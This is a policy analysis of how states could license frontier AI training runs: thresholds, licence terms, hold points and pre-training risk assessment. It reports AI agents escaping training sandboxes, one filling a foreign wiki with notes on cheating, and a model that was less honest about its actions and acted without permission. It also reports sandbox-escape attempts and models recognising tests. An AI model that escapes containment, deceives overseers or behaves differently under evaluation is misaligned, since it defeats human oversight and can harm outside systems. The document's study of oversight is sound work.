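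California's SB 53 is a transparency law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. The run in the standing example uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law would not apply unless post-training took the total past the threshold. Developers must publish a report on a new covered model before or when they deploy it. Large developers must also publish their general approach to catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk from internal use. This last duty covers models before release, but it gives the state no power to approve or refuse anything.

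Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident. In California, that is probably because the law defines a reportable incident largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk. An agent that fills a foreign website with notes on cheating causes no death or injury and may not meet the standard for catastrophic risk.

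New York's RAISE Act closely follows California and requires large developers to register starting in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The state will then know who the large developers are, but registering them does not mean approving any particular training run.

China has the clearest system of permission, and it applies to public services. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, which makes it a form of authorization under the standard in Article 6. The rules mainly address content within China and exempt developers that don't offer their service to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could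 train a very large model for its own use without filing anything under them.

The White House accord has the least legal force of these rules. Six companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could improve how companies run their training, but a company needs nobody's permission to train and could abandon the accord without breaking any law.

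### American controls on access

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, invited developers to show the government certain advanced models before release. The government may take up to 30 days to review a model, focusing on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, so it is not a form of authorization.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to impose something much closer to a license. Its June 12 letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown says in a Mondaq analysis that this covered giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the other Mondaq commentary. It had no quick way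 to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone.

On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

The letters did require permission, because the department could refuse a license, but for Fable 5 they came after release. They also dealt with access to finished models, although Mayer Brown's Mondaq analysis considers a broader reading, under which foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could trigger the license requirement. A company that relied on foreign researchers might then need permission to continue training. An all-American team could do the same training run without a license, though the danger to people abroad would be the same.

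The directive's legal basis is in doubt. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that authority now. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose employees in Canada used Fable 5, has sued to overturn the directive.

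The letters also had a different purpose from Article 6. They relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, which is a concern about American national security rather than the harm abroad that Article 7 requires a state to assess.

Even so, the letters may have made the voluntary review harder to decline. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organizations, and the company agreed. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. As of October 13, the government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

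An informal system might still qualify under Article 6 if developers had to wait for an answer and officials could say no. But this one would come too late for training because it selects models based on their cyber capabilities, which officials can measure only once there is a model to test.

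## What would be licensed, by whom and on what terms?

A license for training has to apply to something that officials can identify before the model exists. The Prevention Articles refer to an "activity" without defining where one activity ends and the next begins, so a state could license the single training run, the developer's continuing training program, the company, or the computing cluster it uses. The choice matters most when the developer later wants to train a larger model.

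### Four things a state could license

The narrowest unit to license is a single training run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this unit. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Licensing each run suits Article 7 because officials can assess one plan with one set of figures. But developers can split runs. Three runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's final checkpoint, could produce much the same model as one run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty partly addresses this by setting a limit ten times lower for any training after pre-training.

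A training program is the series of runs through which a developer makes and updates its models, using the same staff, code and security. Licensing the program would fit what went wrong in 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal server that was part of the company's research environment and not of any one model. If each run had had its own license, it might have been unclear which license covered the server. But a program has no natural end, so a developer could describe almost any new model as the next step in the program it already has permission for.

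Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the company. They argue that much of the danger comes from a developer's conduct rather than the features of any single model. A developer might fail to vet its staff, guard an algorithmic secret badly, or combine two models that are less dangerous apart. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight. They take no position on whether the rules should include a license. A company license would fit Article 6 awkwardly, because the article requires permission for an activity, and a certificate that a company is competent does not show which training runs it may carry out or what harm they could do abroad.

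The last candidate for licensing is the cluster. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes how a state could license hardware, training and deployment separately. In its example, Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model in them and another to release it. Clusters are hard to hide, and the state where the building stands is usually the one that must act. The draft treaty would confine any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to facilities that an international agency monitors. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would be 1,250 times that size. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders 2026) would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI. But regulators could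 tell little about risk from a cluster license, because the same chips can train a weather model or a model that hacks autonomously.

Suppose the developer in the standing example finishes its model and plans a successor with five times the compute, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Which legal question arises depends on the unit the state has chosen to license.

| What the state licensed | How it would treat the successor | What could slip through |
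|---|---|---|
| The single run | As a new activity that needs its own license | Small runs that add up to a large one |
| The program | As a change to a licensed activity, which needs new permission if the change is major | A new model that the developer calls more of the same |
| The company | As nothing new, unless the license limits what the company may train | A dangerous run by a competent company |
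| The cluster | As nothing new, if the hardware stays the same | A dangerous run on approved chips |

In practice, a cluster license would probably catch the successor too, because the same 20,000 chips would need 434 days to train it and the developer would want more chips. It would still miss a small but dangerous fine-tuning run.

Licensing the program seems the best fit for Article 6, provided the license lists the runs it permits. The rule on major changes presupposes an activity that continues long enough to change. If every run were a separate activity, the rule would apply only to changes made during a run. The list prevents the developer from stretching the program to cover whatever it wants to do next.

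### A trigger that works before the run starts

The developer also needs to know whether it has to apply, and it can find out early if the trigger is based on planned compute. The developer in the standing example knows that its run will take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need a license if the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it were 10²⁶. The draft treaty would forbid the run, because it bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

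Officials can check the planned compute a developer reports against its hardware. The 20,000 chips in the running example perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If a developer reserved them for 87 days but reported a plan for only 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to explain what the chips would be doing after the second day. The law would also need to require an unlicensed developer whose run exceeds its plan to stop before reaching the threshold.

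The formula leaves open which computation counts toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include work that a developer repeats after a failed run, or the computation it uses to generate artificial training data. The answer can determine whether a model needs a license. Suppose the developer trains a small model, with 50 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens generated by the model in the standing example. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10²⁵. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10²⁵, at two operations per parameter per token, so the total is well above the threshold if the law counts both. The draft treaty addresses a different loophole, the use of less precise arithmetic, by counting either the raw number of operations or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

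Even a perfect count of training compute would miss some dangerous models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a California bill of that year. Models of this kind also do better when they have more computing power to work through a question, which the training total doesn't include. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together. Training compute is still related to what a model can do, but less closely than when lawmakers first chose it as a measure.

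Basing the duty on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but nobody can measure a capability that a model doesn't have yet. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold, and their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Planned spending, like planned compute, is known in advance. But a spending test only identifies companies, not which of their training runs are dangerous.

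A threshold is also only an administrative convenience, because Article 6 applies to any activity that carries a risk of significant harm abroad. A state that knew of a dangerous run just below its threshold could not ignore it. A workable rule might require a license for any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of planned training compute, and for post-training above a tenth of that. Developers that met the spending test would have to report their smaller runs, and the authority could require a license for any that worried it.

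### From licenses to emergency stops

Licensing was more popular in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI advocated it that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and considered licenses as one way to enforce the standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. Participating countries would refuse to trade certain AI-related goods with countries that failed certification.

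Smith's article, which followed in January 2024, left open how many licenses a state would require. A state could issue one license before development began and attach conditions to every later stage, or license each stage separately. Smith also described a license required only for deployment, which the state would refuse if the developer had trained the model unsafely. This would give developers an incentive to train carefully, but like any release permit, it would not cover models that the developer keeps in-house.

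The draft treaty has the most detailed scheme for authorizing individual runs. Under *Article IV*, countries must report runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before the runs begin. The report includes the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. The agency can deny a run if it doesn't get enough access. It can also approve small modifications in advance, ask for checkpoints, and order a pause if it sees worrying behavior.

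If the agency has not replied after 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. As with tacit consent generally, a run may be approved without anyone having read the application. But the largest run that could be approved this way is one-sixtieth the size of the standing example. The treaty is much stricter than Article 6 on large runs, which it would ban, and somewhat more lenient on small ones.

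Most federal proposals from 2026 would let developers start training without permission but give the government the power to stop them. One example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about the models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new Commerce Department official would register developers and license the organizations that verify their safety. The bill therefore would not require a license for training itself.

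The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. Several other proposals have a similar power:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
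- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the government to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- The SAFE AI Act combines safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", in the words of the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

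The companies' proposals are weaker. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts a mandatory government evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but the evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. This differs greatly from the company's position in 2023. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

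An emergency power is useful, but it is closer to Article 6(3), which covers ending an authorization, than to Article 6(1), which requires prior authorization. It also puts the burden on officials to find the danger and prove that it is imminent while the training run continues. None of the incidents during OpenAI's training in May and June would obviously have met that standard.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, comes closest to requiring prior permission. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had established rules and "model review processes". If developers then had to pass that review before training, the bill would meet Article 6. It would also ban superintelligence outright, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. By the beginning of December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues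 (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

### Who may grant the license

In the International Law Commission's view, a private body may evaluate a developer's risk assessment, but only a governmental authority can grant permission. This distinction helps in judging a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026.

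Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading AI companies would pay for the body, and cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testing would later become mandatory. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

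During the voluntary stage, nobody would need permission, so Article 6 would not be satisfied. The mandatory stage might satisfy it, depending on who makes the final decision. If the standards body tested a model and a federal official then granted or refused the license, this would follow the division of labor that the International Law Commission described. If the body's own approval were final, developers would be getting permission from an organization they fund. In either case, the tests would come after training and before release. To authorize training, the body would have to review plans and security before there was a model to test.

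A self-regulatory body like FINRA relies heavily on government. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to SEC supervision. AI has no comparable body of federal law. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, as Fortune notes, so another agency would probably need a new statute. ARI, an advocacy group, would gradually let approved private assurers take over the checking, but insists that the government keep the authority to act when they fail.

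Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a simpler arrangement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block a model's release from its first day. Such an agency would clearly be a governmental authority. It would still need people who understand the technology, and Smith considers where they might come from. The Commerce Department has experience testing AI and controlling chip exports. The Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience keeping nuclear secrets. Hawley's 2025 bill assigned a mandatory evaluation program to the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

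Either department could meet the Article 6 standard. It matters more that the official who signs the license has enough expert staff to disagree with the private evaluator, because otherwise the evaluator is making the decision.

### A specimen license

The terms below are for the standing example. They assume that the state licenses the developer's program and lists each permitted run.

1. The developer may pre-train one model with up to 500 billion active parameters at the data center named in this license, and may carry out the post-training listed in the schedule.
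2. All training of the model may use no more than 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Work repeated after a failure counts toward this ceiling, as does computation spent generating training data.
3. The developer must encrypt every checkpoint and keep it on the listed servers. The outgoing connection from those servers may not exceed 10 megabits per second.
4. Reinforcement learning may take place only in the types of environment listed in the schedule. The developer must obtain written consent before adding any environment that rewards the model for finding or exploiting software flaws.
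5. No training environment may have a route to the public internet or to another environment, including through a shared internal server. If monitoring detects such a route, the run must stop automatically.
6. The developer must stop and wait for written consent before the first reinforcement learning run, and again before anyone outside the training team uses the model. The authority's silence is not consent.
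7. The developer must report certain incidents within 24 hours: unauthorized access to the weights, loss of control of the model, deception by the model to get around its controls, and unauthorized contact with any outside system, whether or not it causes harm.
8. The license expires after 12 months, or when training reaches the ceiling in condition 2. The authority may suspend or end it earlier if the developer breaks a condition.

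The ceiling leaves room for post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute. At 20 percent, the standing example would need 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is below the ceiling by about a week of computing time on the developer's cluster. The share may well have grown since then. If so, the developer would have to justify a higher ceiling when it applied.

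The speed limit in the third condition protects against theft. Copying the one-terabyte checkpoint at that speed would take more than nine days, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the checkpoint out on a hard drive. Smith's list of possible license terms addresses that risk with controls on staff access and programs to detect insider threats. A full license would need these measures as well as the speed limit.

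Conditions 4 and 5 respond to OpenAI's failures in 2026, but they would make search agents harder to train. The agent that escaped in September was training on a search task, and a developer can't train a model to search the live web if the model can't reach it. The developer could use a stored copy instead, but that would probably produce a somewhat worse search agent. A regulator might reasonably allow exceptions through a monitored connection, but the license's effectiveness would then depend on the monitoring.

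The sixth condition creates two hold points, stages that the operator may not pass without the regulator's consent. The first comes just before the model begins to act, when officials can examine an actual model instead of a plan. The second covers internal use. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in nuclear licensing, where an American reactor needs one permission for construction and another for operation.

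The first three kinds of incident in condition 7 come from the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident, with its deception category simplified. The fourth is meant to cover cases like the German wiki, which would probably fall outside American reporting laws. The expiry date means the authority has to look again even if nothing goes wrong, because the care that due diligence requires changes with the technology.

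### Does licensing give the state too much power?

Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is one of the better-known critics of licensing, though he does not oppose all regulation. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that general-purpose AI creates too many kinds of risk for a single licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration to understand. He also argues that the power to decide who may build such a fundamental technology would be dangerously concentrated and exposed to political pressure from the industry and its opponents. He prefers transparency laws, government testing for national security risks, and private organizations that check companies' claims.

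The objection about scope has less force against a training license under Article 6 than against a general AI regulator. The license only has to address significant harm abroad, and the specimen mostly covers stolen weights and escaping agents. It does not cover biased hiring software or bad medical advice. The agency would still have to judge whether a future model might help somebody build a biological weapon, but private verifiers would find that difficult too.

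The objection about power is harder to answer. An official who can refuse a training run can favor one company over another, or punish a company for its politics. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals to a court would limit such abuse but not eliminate it.

But the events of June 2026 suggest that the government can exercise this power even without a licensing statute. *What Should Be Done*, an essay published that month in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the administration's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Officials could refuse permission without any of the limits a statute could have imposed. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against a vague license. A short list of conditions, fixed in advance, would leave officials less discretion than the informal system did.

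### Would it protect the largest companies?

Smith favors considering licenses but warns that complicated rules could entrench a few powerful companies. The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies developing frontier AI in 2025, and their trigger would not cover a startup that spent less than $1 billion a year.

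This protects companies while they are small, but a challenger would need its first license just as it began to catch up, and the delay might cost it more than the paperwork. The run in the standing example uses about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost about $84 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If the developer had to keep the same chips idle for the six months that Article 8 allows other countries to respond, the wait would cost roughly twice as much as the run. An established company could use the chips for its other models in the meantime, but a company with a single project might have nothing else to run on them.

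A state could reduce the disadvantage by accepting applications before the developer rents its hardware, and by reusing parts of an earlier assessment when the risks are similar. It could not remove the disadvantage entirely without giving other countries less time to reply.

### Free speech and delegation in the United States

An American licensing law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have sometimes treated software as speech. Mark and Scher discuss the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and objected to needing a government license to publish it. A federal district court agreed that the requirement restrained his speech in advance. They report that the Ninth Circuit, on appeal, excluded object code from its ruling, because object code instructs a machine instead of communicating with people. The case never reached the Supreme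 Court, and the law remains unsettled.

From this and later cases, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A training license regulates the computation that produces the weights, so it is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much more vulnerable, because courts presume that the government may not forbid publication in advance unless it can show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

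Even if a court treated training as speech, Mark and Scher expect that licensing would survive as an administrative restraint with adequate procedural safeguards. But Article 8's six-month wait for foreign governments might then be too long. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a specified brief period.

Delegation is the more immediate obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that the Commerce Department could not build a licensing system from its existing powers and that new legislation would be needed. Congress would also have to let the agency change thresholds quickly, and they worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. These domestic limits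 would not excuse the United States under the Prevention Articles, but they mean Congress, not the president, would have to act.

### Moving the training abroad

A developer that dislikes the terms of its license can train in another country. That country would then become the state of origin, but no one could force it to require prior authorization. If it wants the investment, it may choose not to scrutinize the project closely.

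Moving is hard if the developer has to build a new cluster, which needs thousands of scarce chips and a large supply of electricity, but renting is much easier. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers rented restricted American chips in overseas data centers until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026, to address the practice. Although the rule does not concern the licensing of American developers, it shows that the United States is willing to regulate how people abroad use chips designed by American companies. It could conceivably make access to those chips depend on the host country having a licensing system.

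Trager and colleagues' certification plan would apply similar pressure through trade. The draft treaty would go further by denying non-member countries the right to own or operate large numbers of AI chips. Both would need many governments to cooperate, including those with the most to gain from attracting developers.

Without that cooperation, a strict state could meet its own obligation under Article 6 and still be harmed by a model trained in a lax one. This weakens the practical case for licensing alone, but the duty of prevention applies separately to each state of origin. A government therefore can't defend an unlicensed run on its territory by arguing that the developer would otherwise have trained the model abroad.

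## How can a state assess a model before it exists?

Article 7 requires a state that licenses frontier training to base each decision on an assessment of the harm the training could cause abroad. Engineers planning a chemical plant can list what it will contain and how it might fail, but the danger of a frontier model depends largely on its capabilities, which nobody can measure until the model is at least partly trained.

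### What the assessment must contain

The International Law Commission sets only a few requirements. The assessment must take place before the state grants permission, connect the risk to the harm that could follow, and cover effects on people, property and the environment in other countries. States decide the rest in their domestic law, including the format and level of detail.

The Commission cites the 1991 Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context as an example of a fuller list, with nine items. Most apply easily to AI. A developer would describe the training run and its purpose, the alternatives (including not training the model), the possible harm, and its plans for reducing and monitoring that harm. The convention also requires an account of the assessment's predictive methods and assumptions, and of the gaps in knowledge. A developer that expected its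 model to be unable to escape a sandbox would have to explain how it reached that view and what it didn't know.

The Commission recalls that the Trail Smelter tribunal praised the scientific study of the smelter's pollution as probably the most thorough ever made of an area polluted by industrial smoke. The scientists could measure fumes from a smelter that was already running, while officials who license a training run have to start with a forecast because the model does not exist yet.

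### Forecasting from smaller and older models

Developers often forecast a large model's performance by training small ones first. The usual measure is loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, roughly along this curve:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss and C is the compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. The developer fits a, b and c to its small models, then uses them to calculate the large model's loss.

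OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of its compute. In the standing example, a pilot run of that size would occupy the developer's cluster for less than 13 minutes. An authority could therefore ask for pilot runs with every application and place almost no burden on the developer.

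Loss is a poor guide to any particular ability, however. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how performance at specific tasks changes with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. In the others, performance might jump suddenly or get worse as the models grew. A regulator cares most about a few specific abilities, such as breaking into computers, and it can't assume that a good forecast of loss will help much in predicting them.

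Such forecasts also concern what a model can do, but some of the danger comes from what it tends to do. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services even when that might be unsafe.

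An assessment that used the predecessor as its baseline would have been too optimistic. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests the company blames the later training rather than the pre-training. If it is right, no one could have predicted the problem from pre-training compute.

### What tests can miss

Once there are checkpoints, officials can replace some forecasts with tests. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and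 the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at this.

Tests can miss rare behavior even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* (2026). If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attempt in n runs is 0.985ⁿ. With 50 runs, evaluators would have a 47 percent chance of missing the behavior, and they would need about 200 runs to bring that down to 5 percent. Reinforcement learning can involve far more runs than any test. At the same rate, 100,000 runs would include about 1,500 escape attempts.

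Evaluators can also miss rare behavior. If they saw no escape attempts in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, or 300 attempts in 100,000 runs.

Tests can also measure the wrong things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses the long-running model whose internal use the company suspended. OpenAI staff had seen failures that none of the existing pre-deployment tests covered. The company then built new tests from those failures, but an authority relying on the old ones would have approved internal use too early.

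### Deciding in stages

A state can give permission in stages, because the evidence improves as training proceeds. The first decision covers the plan and the containment, and later ones cover the model as it develops. The specimen license sets two hold points for this, one before reinforcement learning and one before internal use.

| Stage | What officials can examine | What they still have to predict |
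|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Planned compute, pilot runs, security of the weights, and the sandbox | Most of what the model will be able to do |
| During pre-training | Checkpoints | What reinforcement learning will add |
| Before reinforcement learning | The pre-trained model, the training tasks and the scoring rules | Which habits the scoring will encourage |
| Before internal use | The trained model and the records of its behavior in training | How it will behave with real tools and on longer tasks |

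Containment is the easiest part to assess early, because the sandbox exists before the model does. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, reach the live internet, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). An authority could require the same test before pre-training. The new model may be better at escaping than the models used in that test, so the developer would need to repeat it with checkpoints from the new run.

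Officials can also decide in advance what must happen if a dangerous ability appears, so they don't have to predict whether it will. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay development or deployment until certain protections are in place. Under a license, for example, if a checkpoint can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, the developer might have to move it to a more secure cluster before starting reinforcement learning. This makes accurate forecasts less important, but the condition takes effect only if testing detects the capability.

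The International Law Commission doesn't discuss hold points, but they fit its text. The Commission describes due diligence as continuous, "affecting every stage related to the conduct of the activity". Article 7 also covers any decision "in respect of" authorization, wording broad enough to include a decision at a hold point. Officials would then need an up-to-date assessment at each hold point and could not rely on the forecast in the original application.

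Stopping a run at a hold point would leave 20,000 chips idle in the standing example. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $960,000 a day, so a week's review would add about 8 percent to the $84 million cost of pre-training. Tests during pre-training need not delay the run, because evaluators can work on a copy of a checkpoint while training continues. A full stop makes more sense before reinforcement learning, when the model is about to start acting.

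OpenAI imposed a hold of this kind on itself in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards. The stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays. But OpenAI itself chose the hold point and decided when the evidence was good enough to continue.

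### Reactors and medicines

American regulators have long licensed nuclear reactors in stages. Under the traditional two-step procedure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a preliminary design before it allows construction, then reviews the final design and safety analysis before it allows operation.

A well-known drawback of the two-step procedure is that the owner has already spent a fortune on the plant by the second decision, and a refusal would waste it. Since 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also offered a combined license, which covers construction and operation and specifies in advance the inspections and tests that the plant must pass before it can load fuel. An AI developer could reasonably want similar certainty about its hold points. But reactor engineers can write precise tests because they know how the finished plant should behave, and AI evaluators know much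 less about how a finished model should, so an authority would need to keep the power to add tests.

Drug trials deal with a similar uncertainty by increasing exposure gradually. The first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people, which limits the damage if the drug turns out to be harmful, and the third may involve several thousand. In the United States, the first trial may begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives the application, unless the agency objects. The procedure therefore relies on tacit consent when the drug's effects on people are least certain.

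The comparison with drug trials works fairly well for internal use, which a developer could begin with a few dozen employees and limited tools. It works less well for training. A drug is the same substance in every phase, so evidence from the first phase still counts in the third. Training changes the model continuously, so the safety of last week's checkpoint is only weak evidence that this week's is safe. A small test population also offers little protection if one escaped agent can reach computers all over the world.

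### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A regulator can combine forecasts, tests and containment in one assessment by asking for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for training has to address a different context, in which the system is still changing inside a sandbox.

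According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause one. Before pre-training, the argument about capability depends on forecasts, and the argument about the model's conduct has almost no evidence to support it. The developer can directly test only the safeguards at this stage, so the first assessment should probably concentrate on them.

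On September 28, 2026, eight days after one of its agents escaped during training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would ideally like this documentation to be a full safety case, but it calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

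Under its guidelines, developers should review the training tasks for ways a model could earn rewards by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026) explains that they should also track how often the model recognizes tests, and set levels at which the run may not go ahead. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because training against it could teach the model to hide its intentions. The guidelines also call for test attacks on the sandbox and on every service the model could reach, live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and records that the agents cannot alter.

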